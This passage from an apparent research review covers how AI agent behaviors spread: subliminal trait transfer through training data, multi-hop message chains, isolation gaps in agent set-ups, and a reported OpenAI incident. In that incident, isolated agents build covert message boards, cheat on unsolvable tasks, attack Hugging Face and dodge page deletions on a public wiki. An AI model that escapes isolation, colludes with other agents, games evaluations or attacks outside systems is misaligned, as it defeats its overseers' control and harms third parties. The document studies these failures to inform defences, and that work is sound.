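None of the experiments above follows a behavior over several hops from one model family to another and back. The long chains in *Mind Viruses* and the 30-assistant groups in *Share-Borne AI Virus* each ran on a single model. The three-hop results in *Contagion Networks* come from DeepSeek agents only. That paper also describes a small pilot that chained GPT-4o, DeepSeek and Claude, but the pilot measured whether the agents' code worked, not how far a preference traveled. The agents solved 5 of 30 problems before the chain and 9 of 30 afterward.

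Text can have a different effect after several hops than after one, because agents rewrite what they pass on. A text that doesn't change model B's behavior when it comes straight from model A might do so after another agent rewords it. Rewording might also remove whatever made a text persuasive. Experiments with a single exposure can't show which effect is more common.

Researchers could easily run chains that alternate between two model families alongside chains of each family alone, all starting with the same behavior. If agents resist advice from another family, the alternating chains should die out first, since every hop crosses between families. If only the reader's model matters, the alternating chains should outlast one type of single-family chain but not the other. About 100 exposures for each pairing of source and reader would usually be enough to distinguish an adoption probability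 of 60% from one of 40%.

Until someone runs such a test, the main reasons to add a second model family are that we don't know which model is more resistant and that a reviewer's mistakes should differ from the writer's. This applies to text that agents read, but the relationship between two models may matter more in subliminal learning, where a model picks up a trait by training on another model's seemingly unrelated output.

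## Experiments on traits passed through training data and unrelated text

Developers often train new models on text that existing models wrote, and the code and logs of an agent team are an obvious source. Behavior can then pass from one agent to a later one through the new model's weights, even if the operator has wiped every context and deleted the notes file. Screening the text may not prevent this, because in subliminal learning the text seems unrelated to the trait.

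### A love of owls in lists of numbers

Cloud and colleagues described the effect in 2025. Their best-known experiment has four steps:

1. A system prompt tells a model that it loves owls. This model is the teacher.
2. The teacher continues short lists of numbers, and a filter discards any answer that contains anything else.
3. The researchers fine-tune a fresh copy of the same model, the student, on the remaining lists. Fine-tuning is further training on a small dataset, and it changes the weights. The student never sees the system prompt.
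4. They ask the student to name its favorite animal. As a control, another student trains on numbers from a model without the owl prompt.

Student models whose teacher preferred owls chose owls 48 percentage points more often than the baseline, as Gisler, He and Qiu recount in *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026). Misaligned teachers also passed on their misalignment through numbers, even after the researchers filtered out numbers with negative associations.

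The effect was strong only when teacher and student started from the same base model. One possible explanation is that a model's preference for owls and the numbers it generates depend on the same weights, so a prompt about owls also slightly changes the numbers. A student with the same weights can match those numbers most easily by making the same internal change, which also gives it the preference for owls. In a model with different weights, owls and numbers are connected differently. In support of this explanation, Cloud and colleagues showed theoretically that, under certain conditions, training on a teacher's output moves a student toward the teacher if both started from the same weights.

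*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the internal change might work like a steering vector, a fixed quantity that researchers add to a model's internal activity to push its behavior in some direction. The researchers found that a system prompt about loving cats acts much like such a vector, and that the student learns a similar one. When they removed the vector from the teacher while it wrote the numbers, students acquired almost none of the preference. Undoing the student's change along its own vector removed over half of the preference, but not all of it.

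Their account also suggests why traits transfer poorly between models. Blank and colleagues gave Qwen and OLMo models their own steering vectors for ten traits and measured whether this helped them predict text written by a teacher with the same trait. The vectors helped reliably when the teacher was the same model, but the OLMo model became worse at predicting the Qwen teacher's numbers. This evidence is indirect, because the test didn't train one model on the other's output.

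Researchers still disagree about how these traits are passed on. Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, found that student models imitate a steering vector if the researchers steered the teacher model with one, but not if the teacher only had a system prompt.

### How much a different model family helps

Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, tested which shared properties matter. They used small models with public training histories, so they could vary the starting weights and the order of the original training text separately. The table shows how often students trained on number lists had a stronger preference than every control student, and how much those students gained over their matched controls.

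| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different text order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, same text order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Pythia and OLMo, which have different architectures | 14% | 2.5 points |

A shared base model is therefore not necessary, but it makes a very large difference. The cross-model figures may be higher than ordinary use would produce, because the strongest results in Pythia often came after the student had trained for so long that its general language ability had suffered.

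Using a teacher from a different model family gives much less protection if the student learns from the teacher's probabilities instead of its text. In this method, the student writes the text and the teacher supplies its probability for every possible next word. Tang and colleagues found that a preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs. In 13 of them, the teacher from another model influenced the student more than a teacher built from the student's own base model did.

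Some of this transfer was probably not very subliminal, because a bear-loving teacher gives higher probabilities to animal names, and the student learns from these probabilities even if no animal appears in the text. In a variant that used only the teacher's most likely words, removing animal names from the training signal sharply reduced transfer. Removing them eliminated nearly all of the transfer from a smaller Pythia model to a larger one.

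Model families also differ in how readily they learn from their own output. In *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026) repeated the original experiment with three families, each serving as its own teacher. They also tested preferences for actors and politicians, and tried chess moves as an alternative to numbers. Qwen showed the largest effect. After training on numbers from a teacher that liked Donald Trump, it named him in about 78% of answers, compared with 0.06% for the control student. Gemma showed a smaller effect, and Ministral almost none for any trait or task. Some preferences moved the wrong way, as when Qwen became less likely to name elephants, dogs or tigers after training on numbers from teachers that loved them.

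The Ministral result may depend on how the researchers trained the model, so it doesn't establish that Ministral is immune. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen students on the same 25,800 number lists in different ways. A student whose weights could all change named cats as its favorite animal 3% of the time. A student trained with low-rank adaptation, which restricts weight changes to a few directions, named cats 87% of the time. With 500,000 lists, both methods transferred the preference strongly.

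Several earlier researchers concluded that subliminal learning depends on low-rank adaptation, apparently because they used too little data to see it without that method. Feng and colleagues expected restricted training to limit the transfer of hidden traits, but found the opposite. An operator therefore can't conclude that a dataset is safe just because one student model trained on it shows no hidden trait.

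### Why filtering by meaning fails

Gisler and colleagues tested ordinary sentences, a less artificial kind of training data than lists of numbers, using GPT-4.1 nano as both teacher and student. They gave the teacher a system prompt about loving an animal and asked it to paraphrase 1,000 sentences faithfully. A second model scored each paraphrase for accuracy, and the researchers discarded any that scored 0.95 or less.

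When the sentences had nothing to do with animals, students of the dolphin-loving teacher chose dolphins 19.1 percentage points more often than students of a neutral teacher. The researchers then had the teacher paraphrase insults to dolphins, such as one calling them vicious bullies, and the students' preference for dolphins still rose by 18.1 points. For eagles, the increase was 11.1 points with unrelated sentences and 12.8 with insults. Neutral paraphrases of the same insults had no clear effect, so frequent mentions of the animal alone don't explain the increases.

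The effect was much weaker for elephants and wolves and not statistically significant for owls. Another check found that fewer than 0.5% of the paraphrases softened the insults, which is probably too few to explain the result.

A filter that judges what a sentence means could not reliably catch this, because the meaning was right. Looking for statistical patterns may not work either. Van der Weijden and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell ordinary numbers from those generated by a teacher model with a preference for pandas, and it did barely better than chance.

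Filters are more likely to catch a trait when it passes between model families. In a variant called phantom transfer, the teacher answers everyday questions, and filters remove any answer that hints at its preference. The preference still reaches students from other families. Feng and colleagues explain that later investigations found subtle traces of the preference in these answers, which people and language models can often spot. A stricter filter could therefore help, although the original one missed the traces even though it targeted that preference.

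### Hidden associations without training

Seemingly unrelated text can also influence an agent that only reads it. In *Thought Virus*, Weckbecker, Müller and colleagues (2026) used the fact that mentioning certain numbers makes a model more likely to name a particular animal. They told the first agent in a chain of six to love one of these numbers and to spread its enthusiasm. Each agent then wrote to the next. The researchers discarded the few conversations that mentioned the animal, so none of the remaining messages named it.

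Afterward, they showed each agent the messages it had sent or received and asked for its favorite animal. Talking about any number changed the answers, so they also ran the chain with randomly chosen numbers for comparison. The table shows how many times more often agents named the target animal with the selected numbers than with random ones, averaged over ten selected numbers. The second row gives the median of the published averages for ten animals.

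| | Seed | Hop 1 | Hop 2 | Hop 3 | Hop 4 | Hop 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lion | 20.2 | 6.3 | 5.0 | 3.3 | 2.0 | 2.1 |
| Median of ten animals | 5.1 | 2.3 | 1.8 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.3 |

Most of the effect disappeared in the first hop or two. By the fifth hop, it was statistically significant for only three of the ten animals. A large ratio can also correspond to a small absolute change. The strongest lion number made the seed name lions about 1,386 times as often as a model with no conversation, so that baseline must be less than 0.1% of answers. At the fifth hop, the same number made the last agent name lions 9.4 times as often as the baseline, which is still less than 1% of answers.

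Weckbecker and colleagues also tested truthfulness in a chain of three agents. They compared numbers that made the first agent more accurate on questions about common misconceptions with numbers that made it less accurate. The average gap in accuracy was 1.0 percentage point for the first agent and 0.4 for the third. The conversation itself had a larger effect, with average accuracy at 71–74% afterward, compared with 79% for a model that had not taken part. The preprint of *Thought Virus* had a subtitle about "viral misalignment". The newer subtitle in the conference listing, about spreading biases, fits these results better.

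Rewording the messages might not stop the spread, because agents can keep the number and change everything around it. But the messages promote the number openly, as the agents in Papadopoulos and colleagues' experiments did with an ideology. A filter that looked for agents urging each other to love a number might therefore catch many of the messages, although one that looked for the animal would find nothing. Wiping the agents' contexts should also work, since their weights don't change.

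Weckbecker and colleagues ran Qwen and Llama in separate chains and expect the link between a number and an animal to be specific to each model. If they are right, a Llama agent in a Qwen chain might adopt the enthusiasm for the number without the preference for lions. It could still pass the number to another Qwen agent, exposing it to the association with lions. Adding a second model family would therefore mean fewer affected agents, but it wouldn't necessarily stop the preference from reaching later Qwen agents.

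### Contamination that cycles between data and models

The chains above end after a few agents, but text that models publish can enter the training data of many later models, which then publish more. Wang (2026), in *Epidemiology of Model Collapse*, describes this cycle with an epidemic model in which datasets and AI models infect each other. The subject is model collapse, the loss of quality and variety when models train on other models' output, so the results apply only loosely to hidden traits. The reproduction number is

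R0 = √(a × b)

where a is the rate at which models contaminate datasets divided by the rate at which contaminated datasets drop out of use or get cleaned, and b is the equivalent ratio for datasets contaminating models. The square root appears because contamination has to pass through both a dataset and a model to complete one cycle.

It also makes a single measure less effective, since halving one contamination rate lowers R0 by only about 29%. In Wang's main scenario, R0 is 2.62, and to bring it below 1 by cleaning datasets alone, contaminated datasets would have to disappear about seven times as fast. Wang calls these values illustrative, and they rest on rough estimates of how much online text is synthetic and how well detectors work.

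Wang also tested whether training on text from several models slows the decline. In each generation, one, three or five copies of GPT-2, a small model from 2019, wrote the same total amount of text, and new copies trained on it. Wang measured perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts real text poorly. After seven rounds on purely synthetic text, perplexity had risen more than in the control, by 87.6 points with one source and 85.6 points with three or five. The difference between one source and several was on the edge of statistical significance. When half of the training text was real, perplexity rose about 2.2 points more than in the control with either one source or five.

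Keeping real text in the mix helped far more than adding sources. But all the sources were copies of GPT-2, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen with different model families.

### Choosing and checking training data

Suppose the operator of the six coding agents wants to train the next model on their finished work. Deleting agent 1's note and every file that mentions disabling tests would remove the explicit advice. But if the new model shares the agents' base model, the remaining code could still pass on a tendency to take shortcuts. Nobody knows how likely that is. Most experiments use simple preferences, and Feng and colleagues list the transfer of more complex behavior as an open question.

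Gisler and colleagues suggest tracking where training data came from and testing the model that wrote it for undesirable traits. Unlike a label on a message, this record doesn't depend on a model's response to it, because the operator uses it to decide what to leave out of the training data. With a record of what each agent had read before it wrote each file, the operator could exclude everything that agents 1 and 2 produced after the first shortcut, including code that looks fine. This would also discard a lot of good code.

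Testing the teacher model that wrote the training data is useful but can miss how strongly it will pass on a preference. In Tang and colleagues' experiments, teachers with similar preferences passed them on to very different degrees, depending on how their own training documents had expressed the preference. The provenance record should therefore cover the teacher's training as well as its name.

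Training a new model on text from a different model family would reduce the hidden transfer of traits, and a content filter could look for visible ones. A mixed team only partly achieves this reduction, because some of its work still comes from the new model's own family. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) cites earlier work in which mixing data from teachers with different biases inhibited subliminal learning, but considers it unlikely that a developer would have several equally capable teachers with unrelated biases. In the paper's experiments, replacing up to 20% of a biased teacher's data with data from the trusted student model reduced the transfer of the teacher's preference but also reduced how much the student learned.

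The same paper tested inoculation prompting, in which the training prompt asks for the unwanted trait so that the student associates the trait with that prompt instead of showing it in general. This hardly affected what the student learned, though it worked better the more precisely the prompt described the trait. It would therefore be of little use to an operator who doesn't know which trait to describe.

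Checking the trained model may be more practical than searching the data. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to identify a hidden trait from the weights of a single trained model, which worked for nearly every student model tested. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) proposes a method for discovering and preventing hidden transfer without knowing the trait in advance. An operator could use such methods to quarantine each new model until it passes. However, a trait such as a willingness to disable tests may be harder to recognize than a favorite animal.

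## Audits of deployed systems and reports of incidents

Researchers know which channels exist in an experiment because they built them. The operator of a deployed system may not know every channel between its agents, so agents that appear separate in the design can still reach one another. Wu and colleagues found several such gaps in separation when they audited public software for running agents, and OpenAI's agents exploited similar gaps on a large scale in the summer of 2026.

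### An audit of 14 set-ups

Wu and colleagues looked for paths between agents that have separate tasks and should not interact. They examined 14 deployment cases in 15 public code repositories, covering agents that write code, browse websites, operate phones and desktops, or handle business requests. All were systems for evaluating agents, where a developer may run many copies at once on different test tasks. They read the default settings and published launch instructions, then tested selected mechanisms with five probes on their own machine.

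One probe used mini-SWE-agent, a coding-agent tool that gives each agent its own container but puts all the containers on the same default network. The researchers started a small service in one container and used it to send three newly generated markers to a second container. All three arrived intact, although the containers shared no folders. Turning off the second container's network blocked the transfer, but the container could still run commands.

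Other set-ups drew the boundary differently:

| Set-up | What separate runs share | Finding | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| mini-SWE-agent | A default network | Data passed between containers | Probe |
| Harbor | No network, because each project has its own | The attempt to read from the other container timed out | Probe |
| Inspect | No network, because its generated templates turn it off | No network path | Settings |
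| τ-bench, retail tasks | No data, because each trial loads a fresh copy | Two copies stayed independent | Probe |
| SWE-bench Pro, scoring stage | A workspace for attempts at the same task | One attempt could overwrite another's files | Probe |
| WebArena, run through BrowserGym | Website accounts and the applications behind them | A possible channel | Settings |

In WebArena, two agents with separate browser sessions can still log in to the same account on the same test website. One could save text there and the other could find it, even if the second starts after the first has finished. Separate networks would not prevent this. Scheduling rules make interference less likely by limiting which tasks run at the same time, but they don't remove what an agent has saved.

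The audit shows that these paths exist, but it doesn't show that agents use them. No language model took part in the container probe, and the researchers gave the receiving container the other container's address, which an agent would have had to find for itself. The 14 cases are not a random sample, so they can't show how common such gaps are.

The name of a tool or benchmark does not reliably show whether its agents are isolated, because people run the same benchmark on different infrastructure. The operator of the six coding agents would have to test the actual installation. One simple test is to put a random string in one agent's environment and try to read it from the other agents' environments, including through every service they can all log in to.

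### A message board among isolated agents

In July 2026, OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit a specified security flaw in a piece of software. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone and without internet access. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two people from METR, a research organization, and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' messages and transcripts. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized message board. About 700 of these agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

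The channel was an internal service from which the agents installed software packages. They all used the same copy, and it did not hide one user's activity from another. An agent could leave short texts there with only the permissions it needed to install a package. As with the shared accounts in WebArena, the agents had separate environments but relied on a shared service.

This was not the agents' first board. OpenAI's technical report on the incident, also from August 2026, gives the earlier history:

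- On May 12, an agent in a training run left a note asking others for a file that it could not reach. Other agents began to find such notes the next day.
- Around May 26, an internal team at OpenAI noticed an agent using the board.
- On June 27, a security alert led responders to the board, but the on-call staff advised that the evaluation did not have to stop.
- On July 4, heavy traffic from the agents brought the service down. OpenAI then rebuilt it, removed a shared login and blocked the weaknesses that agents had exploited. According to METR, the rebuild also erased the messages.
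- On July 7, OpenAI restarted its cybersecurity evaluations. By the next day, agents had found a different way to leave messages in the rebuilt service.

The rebuild failed to keep the agents apart because it removed the old messages and some weaknesses but left in place the service that connected all the agents. The tendency to look for such a channel was also partly in the weights, so an agent with an empty context and an empty board could start looking again. The main model in the incident, an internal research model, had trained while the earlier board existed. When OpenAI later reviewed its training runs, it found that agents had occasionally improvised channels to work together and that training had reinforced this. OpenAI believes the habit grew out of training with an official collaboration tool.

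On July 19, agents running on a different internal model found files that earlier agents had left in the shared service. They used these files to regain administrator access without having to repeat the original break-in.

### Contagion, shared inputs or independent discovery

Contagion may explain why so many agents gathered on one board, but Wu and colleagues also raise shared inputs, independent discovery and another, unrecognized channel as possible reasons. The reports by METR and OpenAI suggest that different explanations fit different stages of the incident.

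Shared inputs probably explain most of the initial search for ways to cheat. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved, and METR cites the benchmark developers' estimate that 30–40% are impossible to solve as intended. Those 198 tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Like the faulty test in the example of the six coding agents, they gave many agents the same reason to look for a shortcut. In the epidemic model, this corresponds to seeds appearing in clusters.

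The same inputs also help explain how agents found the board, and this explanation doesn't require a hidden channel. An agent that could not solve its task tended to explore the package service, one of the few things it could reach, and there it could see traces of other agents.

Agents sometimes invented the same thing independently. One agent set up the main board without knowing that another board had already been active for about five hours. On July 9, an agent created a personal mailbox on the main board, but nobody used it. About five hours later, a second agent had the same idea, apparently without having seen the first mailbox. Later, another agent inspected an existing mailbox and wrote in its reasoning that it would follow the new convention. METR could tell copying from reinvention only because it had the agents' reasoning, since all of these mailboxes would look like the spread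 of one idea from the board alone.

Contagion best explains how the attack grew. About 20% of the agents on the board were working on Hugging Face when one of them found a way to extract data from its servers. Another agent reproduced the method and posted it, and hundreds switched to the attack. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90% took part. Many recognized that the attack was outside their task. One agent called it malicious and did not take part, but such refusals were rare.

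The agents' shared goal made the posts more persuasive. METR had an AI system classify the reasons given by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Of these, 97 hoped to learn how the test scored their work, 25 had an assignment from another agent, and 21 mentioned helping their peers or the group. An agent could have several reasons, and METR did not have time to check the system's output carefully. The classifications suggest that the agents were motivated by the unsolvable tasks and got their plan from the board.

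The 90% figure covers only agents that found the board, and they had already spent hours on it when it was largely devoted to cheating. Nearly all of them ran on a model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate. The figure therefore doesn't estimate the probability of adoption in an ordinary team.

False beliefs spread on the board as well. Within hours, agents had worked out how to produce a passing answer, but they did not submit it because they thought the scoring system would also read their transcripts and reject an answer obtained by cheating. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check. METR traces the belief to a research paper about the benchmark that the agents had read, so it began as a shared input before agents repeated it to newcomers. For example, the agent that started the main board handed its notes to a successor with the same task and warned it that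 the scoring was strict. The successor then organized hundreds of agents to try to get around the nonexistent check.

That handover resembles the inherited work in RogueHandoff-20, except that here the recipient asked for it. Correcting this one claim through fact-checking might have ended much of the activity, but it would have done so by letting the agents cheat successfully.

### Two models, and labels that the agents made

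The incident involved two OpenAI models. METR estimates that the internal model accounted for about 95% of the agents in the attack and GPT-5.6 Sol for about 5%. But in the main set of transcripts from agents that had interacted with the board, 122 of 1,196 (about 10%) came from GPT-5.6 Sol. If both figures are right, roughly three in ten of the GPT-5.6 Sol agents that reached the board joined the attack, compared with about six in ten of the others.

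This suggests that GPT-5.6 Sol may have been harder to recruit, but the 5% is a rough estimate, and the two groups may have differed in when they started or how long they could run. OpenAI found that agents allowed to work longer were more likely to take part in the board. Both models also come from one developer, so the comparison can't show whether a second model family would have helped.

The agents also developed their own provenance label. On July 13, one agent accidentally posted under another's name and triggered an unwanted action. Agents then began to sign important messages cryptographically, so that others could check who had issued an order to proceed or wait. At least 19 agents published keys, and they sent 429 signed messages by the end of the day. In at least one case, an agent appears to have acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

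No agent on the board had the authority to order an attack, so signing an order could not authorize one. The signatures probably made the group more effective at what it was doing.

### How the attack ended, and what OpenAI changed

The attack ended without a planned quarantine. Early on July 12, many of the agents stopped at the same moment, including all those METR identified as the attack's main coordinators. METR suspects that some outside process shut them down but doesn't know which. According to Hugging Face's timeline, which METR cites, the remaining agents' access was removed on July 13. OpenAI linked its agents to the attack only on July 20, the day after an alert about other activity on its own systems. It then disabled 311 repositories that agents had used for their messages, about eight weeks after an internal team first noticed an agent on a board.

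Most of the changes OpenAI describes strengthen isolation. It removed the package service from this research environment, whereas the rebuild in early July had only closed particular weaknesses. High-risk agents must now run in virtual machines with two independent layers of network controls. OpenAI is also isolating, restricting or replacing the supporting services that agents can still reach.

Other changes should make quarantine faster. Automated monitors read agents' reasoning and actions and are meant to notify staff within 30 minutes of concerning activity. OpenAI expects staff to pause the work if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that an alert is false. It is also developing severity levels for incidents that include unauthorized coordination between agents. The responders who saw the board in June had no such rule for recognizing that it mattered.

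OpenAI calculates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, since the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. But the incident is an easy test, because OpenAI expanded the monitoring after it knew what had happened. Agents that had learned to hide their intentions would be harder to detect.

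To lower adoption, OpenAI plans to train its models to resist messages from unverified channels. In tests of its existing safeguards, agents using the software and system prompt from its Codex coding product tried to compromise outside infrastructure less than 1% as often as agents using a generic research prompt. OpenAI calls these experiments preliminary. The published figure doesn't separate agents that start an attack from agents that join one, though the earlier experiments showed that these are different tendencies.

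### A public wiki as a channel

OpenAI's agents also left messages on the open internet. Outside researchers who call themselves the Nightingale collective found them on DSEWiki, a largely dormant German wiki for programmers, and reconstructed the episode from its edit history. *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (Ars Technica, 2026) reports that the collective counted 18,000 messages under 3,700 names over six weeks. Reuters counted more than 15,000 edits, according to the technology site tbreak. The agents used the messages to share test answers and ways around restrictions. They identified themselves as OpenAI's, and Wu and colleagues report that OpenAI has acknowledged that agents used a public wiki as a message board.

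According to a timeline published by the software developer Simon Willison, agents began posting on the wiki on May 24, and a moderator tried to clean up by removing their pages on June 2. In the week from June 16, agents made about 13,000 edits. On June 19, they noticed that somebody was deleting pages in alphabetical order, so they made backup copies with names beginning with ZZZ. Their activity stopped on June 22, presumably because OpenAI had shut them down, but there was one more burst at the start of July.

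Neither the moderator nor OpenAI could both clean up the wiki and stop the agents from writing to it, because the moderator didn't control the agents and OpenAI didn't control the wiki. This is a reason to keep agents off public sites where anyone can post.

How the behavior spread is less clear from the wiki. METR could trace messages on the internal board to individual transcripts and found that a name usually belonged to one agent. An edit history alone doesn't show how many agents used a name, so the 3,700 names could represent more or fewer than 3,700 agents. It also doesn't show whether an agent followed another's message to the wiki, found the site through a search or had a task that led there.

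Public posts have spread behavior much less on MoltBook, where agents tried to start self-spreading messages but none had large, lasting success. Papadopoulos and colleagues conclude that such messages pose "a real but currently limited risk". Behavior may have spread less there because the posts asked agents to promote ideas of no use to them, while the posts on OpenAI's boards offered help with tasks the agents were already trying to finish. If so, low rates of spread on a social network are weak evidence that a team of agents with a common problem is safe.

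### The limits of case reports

The main weakness of the evidence from OpenAI is the lack of a control group. METR studied transcripts from agents that had used the board, so it can't compare them with agents that had similar tasks but never found the board. Some agents might have attacked outside systems even without the board. In May, during training, one agent used an exposed Hugging Face login to look for a missing file, apparently without any prompting from another agent.

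The reports also lack the denominators needed to calculate how often such incidents occur. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, of which 1,200 were on the board, but it has not published the exact total. Nobody outside the company knows how many earlier evaluations ran without any contact between agents. METR mentions reports of improvised boards among other companies' agents, but these can't be used to calculate a rate either, because companies have little reason to report cases where isolation holds.

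Companies also influence what becomes public. OpenAI chose the dates and agreed on the questions for METR's investigation, and it could remove confidential details from the report. METR received no payment apart from free use of OpenAI's models, and it states that OpenAI removed nothing important to its conclusions except where noted. But the agreed scope excluded the earlier boards, the later break-in to OpenAI's own systems and how the behavior arose in training. METR considers the root cause one of the two core subjects of a proper investigation, according to the news site The Decoder, but so far only OpenAI has given a public account of it. After the wiki episode came to light, a New York state legislator asked whether OpenAI had deliberately stonewalled Congress while answering the European Union, according to Fortune (2026).

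METR had full access, but many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so it delegated most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. These agents made mistakes that the investigators did not notice for some time, and they tended to adopt the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading. METR found no sign that the agents had lied, but it could not rule this out. The message counts are probably more reliable than the descriptions of motives, because the counts depend less on an AI system's judgment.

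OpenAI may already have the data for a better comparison. Since only about 1,200 agents used the board, many others probably worked on the same unsolved tasks without seeing it. If few of those agents tried to break into outside systems, contagion would account for most of the attack. If many did, the board mainly helped agents coordinate break-ins they would have tried alone, and closing it would have prevented less.

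## What the measures cost in lost collaboration

OpenAI responded to its agents' message boards mainly by closing channels. This did little harm, because those agents were supposed to work alone. But when agents are supposed to cooperate, any measure that blocks, delays or discredits a useful message harms the team's work. How much depends heavily on the task, and on some tasks one agent does better than any team.

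### What agents gain by sharing

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared single agents with several kinds of team. They tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six sets of tasks, and gave each team the same total computing budget as a single agent. In one kind of team, the agents worked separately and the system joined their outputs without comparing them. In another, the agents discussed the task. In a third, a coordinator handed out subtasks and checked the results.

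The table gives the change in success rate relative to a single agent, so +81% means a rise from 35% to 63%.

| Task | One agent's success rate | Separate agents | Agents that discuss | Agents with a coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | +57% | +75% | +81% |
| Web research | 32% | −35% | +9% | 0% |
| Office tasks | 63% | −11% | +6% | −1% |
| Fixing software | 52% | −15% | −5% | −3% |
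| Planning in Minecraft | 57% | −70% | −42% | −50% |

On five sets of tasks, teams that communicated did better than separate agents. But they clearly beat a single agent only in financial analysis, where agents can study regulation, company filings and operations in parallel. In the planning tasks, each step depends on the one before, and coordinators split up jobs that one agent could finish in three steps. On the sixth set, command-line tasks, separate agents solved 35%, about the same as a single agent, and did better than teams with a coordinator, which solved 28%.

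The software-fixing tasks are the closest match to the work of the six coding agents. Separate agents succeeded in 44% of cases and communicating teams in 49–51%, so isolation lowered the success rate by about five to seven percentage points. Each model attempted only 20 of these tasks, so chance could explain much of that gap. Also, nobody chose the best of the separate answers, and a reviewer who did so would probably recover part of the loss.

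The study's most reliable finding is that extra agents tend to stop helping once a single agent succeeds on about 45% of tasks. Current models exceed that rate on more kinds of work than the strongest models tested, which included GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, so an operator could probably replace a team with a single agent on more tasks without losing much.

Anthropic found larger gains from sharing when agents searched 15 open-source projects for security flaws. It gave 45 agents running on Claude Mythos Preview a common forum and told them to review one another's findings. They found 266 flaws, while agents that each searched an assigned part of the code alone found 21. However, the forum group used about four times as many tokens, and roughly half of its flaws were outside the code assigned to the lone agents. Within that code, the two methods used about the same number of tokens per flaw.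 Only 12 flaws appeared in both groups' results.

Some models hardly collaborate even when they can. When Anthropic had groups of agents build a game together, Claude Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview avoided conflicting changes mostly by keeping to their own files. Of the five models tested, only Claude Sonnet 5 both worked on shared files and got most of its changes accepted. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview already work almost separately, so they would lose much less collaboration than Sonnet 5 if isolated on a project like this.

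### Errors that no colleague corrects

Isolation also stops agents from correcting one another. Kim, Gu and colleagues report an error factor of 17.2 for separate agents, 7.8 for agents that discussed and 4.4 for agents with a coordinator. This factor is an estimate of extra computational work based on the agents' logs, not a count of wrong results. Averaged over all the tasks, single agents failed 53% of the time, separate agents 63%, agents that discussed 52% and agents with a coordinator 54%. Separate agents failed about 1.2 times as often as a single agent. Once the researchers accounted for other features of the teams, the error factor had no significant effect on performance.

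A theorem in *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) gives another reason not to read 17.2 as a failure rate. If each of n agents independently makes an error with probability p, and any uncaught error spoils the result, the chance of failure is 1 − (1 − p)^n, the same form as the chance of a seed. This is at most n × p. The main comparison used no more than four agents, which could multiply the failure rate by at most four. A team of six agents, each with a 10% chance of error, fails 47% of the time, but only 14% of the time if a coordinator catches three quarters of the errors. The coordinator can do this by reading finished work, so an operator can keep much of the benefit without letting the agents read one another's notes.

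More direct measurements also show that checking helps. In Kim, Gu and colleagues' experiments, factual errors fell by 23% on average in teams that communicated and rose by 5% among agents that worked separately. The separate agents overlooked previously established information in 24% of cases, compared with 8% for teams with a coordinator.

*Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026) reports the opposite in groups of large models, which reached near-total consensus and corrected almost nothing. Smaller models stayed more independent. The two results may be compatible, since a coordinator's job is to look for mistakes, while a peer agent can simply agree. If so, isolating strong models from each other removes less correction than expected, as long as something still checks their work.

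### The cost of making agents suspicious

Labels and warnings leave channels open but can make agents distrust useful messages. *Multi-Agent Security Tax* (Peigné, Kniejski and colleagues, 2025) measured this effect in a simulated chemistry laboratory run by seven agents, including a manager, a literature specialist, a safety adviser and a technician who controlled a robot. The manager received a genuine research task. After the agents had processed two messages, the researchers sent one agent a malicious message meant to make the laboratory carry out an explosive reaction. They never sent it to the manager or the technician, so the instruction had to pass through other agents to reach the robot.

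The researchers tested two defenses, each in a passive and an active version. One was an instruction in the system prompt to watch for attempts at manipulation. The other, which they call a vaccine, was a false memory of having safely handled a malicious message about something else. The agent only resisted in the passive versions, but also warned the other agents in the active ones.

Each combination of model and defense went through 36 simulations with 12 different malicious messages. In a separate test, agents received 180 harmless but unusual requests for each combination. The first number in each table cell is the percentage of simulations without an explosion, and the second is the percentage of harmless requests accepted.

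| Model | No defense | Passive instruction | Active instruction | Passive memory | Active memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 86 / 92 | 72 / 80 | 67 / 88 | 94 / 97 | 81 / 96 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 86 / 64 | 100 / 29 | 100 / 43 | 94 / 64 | 92 / 63 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 81 / 98 | 94 / 68 | 92 / 74 | 78 / 97 | 97 / 97 |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 81 / 92 | 100 / 26 | 100 / 17 | 100 / 92 | 94 / 92 |
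| GPT-4o mini | 50 / 92 | 69 / 64 | 81 / 78 | 50 / 91 | 86 / 91 |
| Average | 77 / 87 | 87 / 52 | 88 / 61 | 83 / 88 | 90 / 88 |

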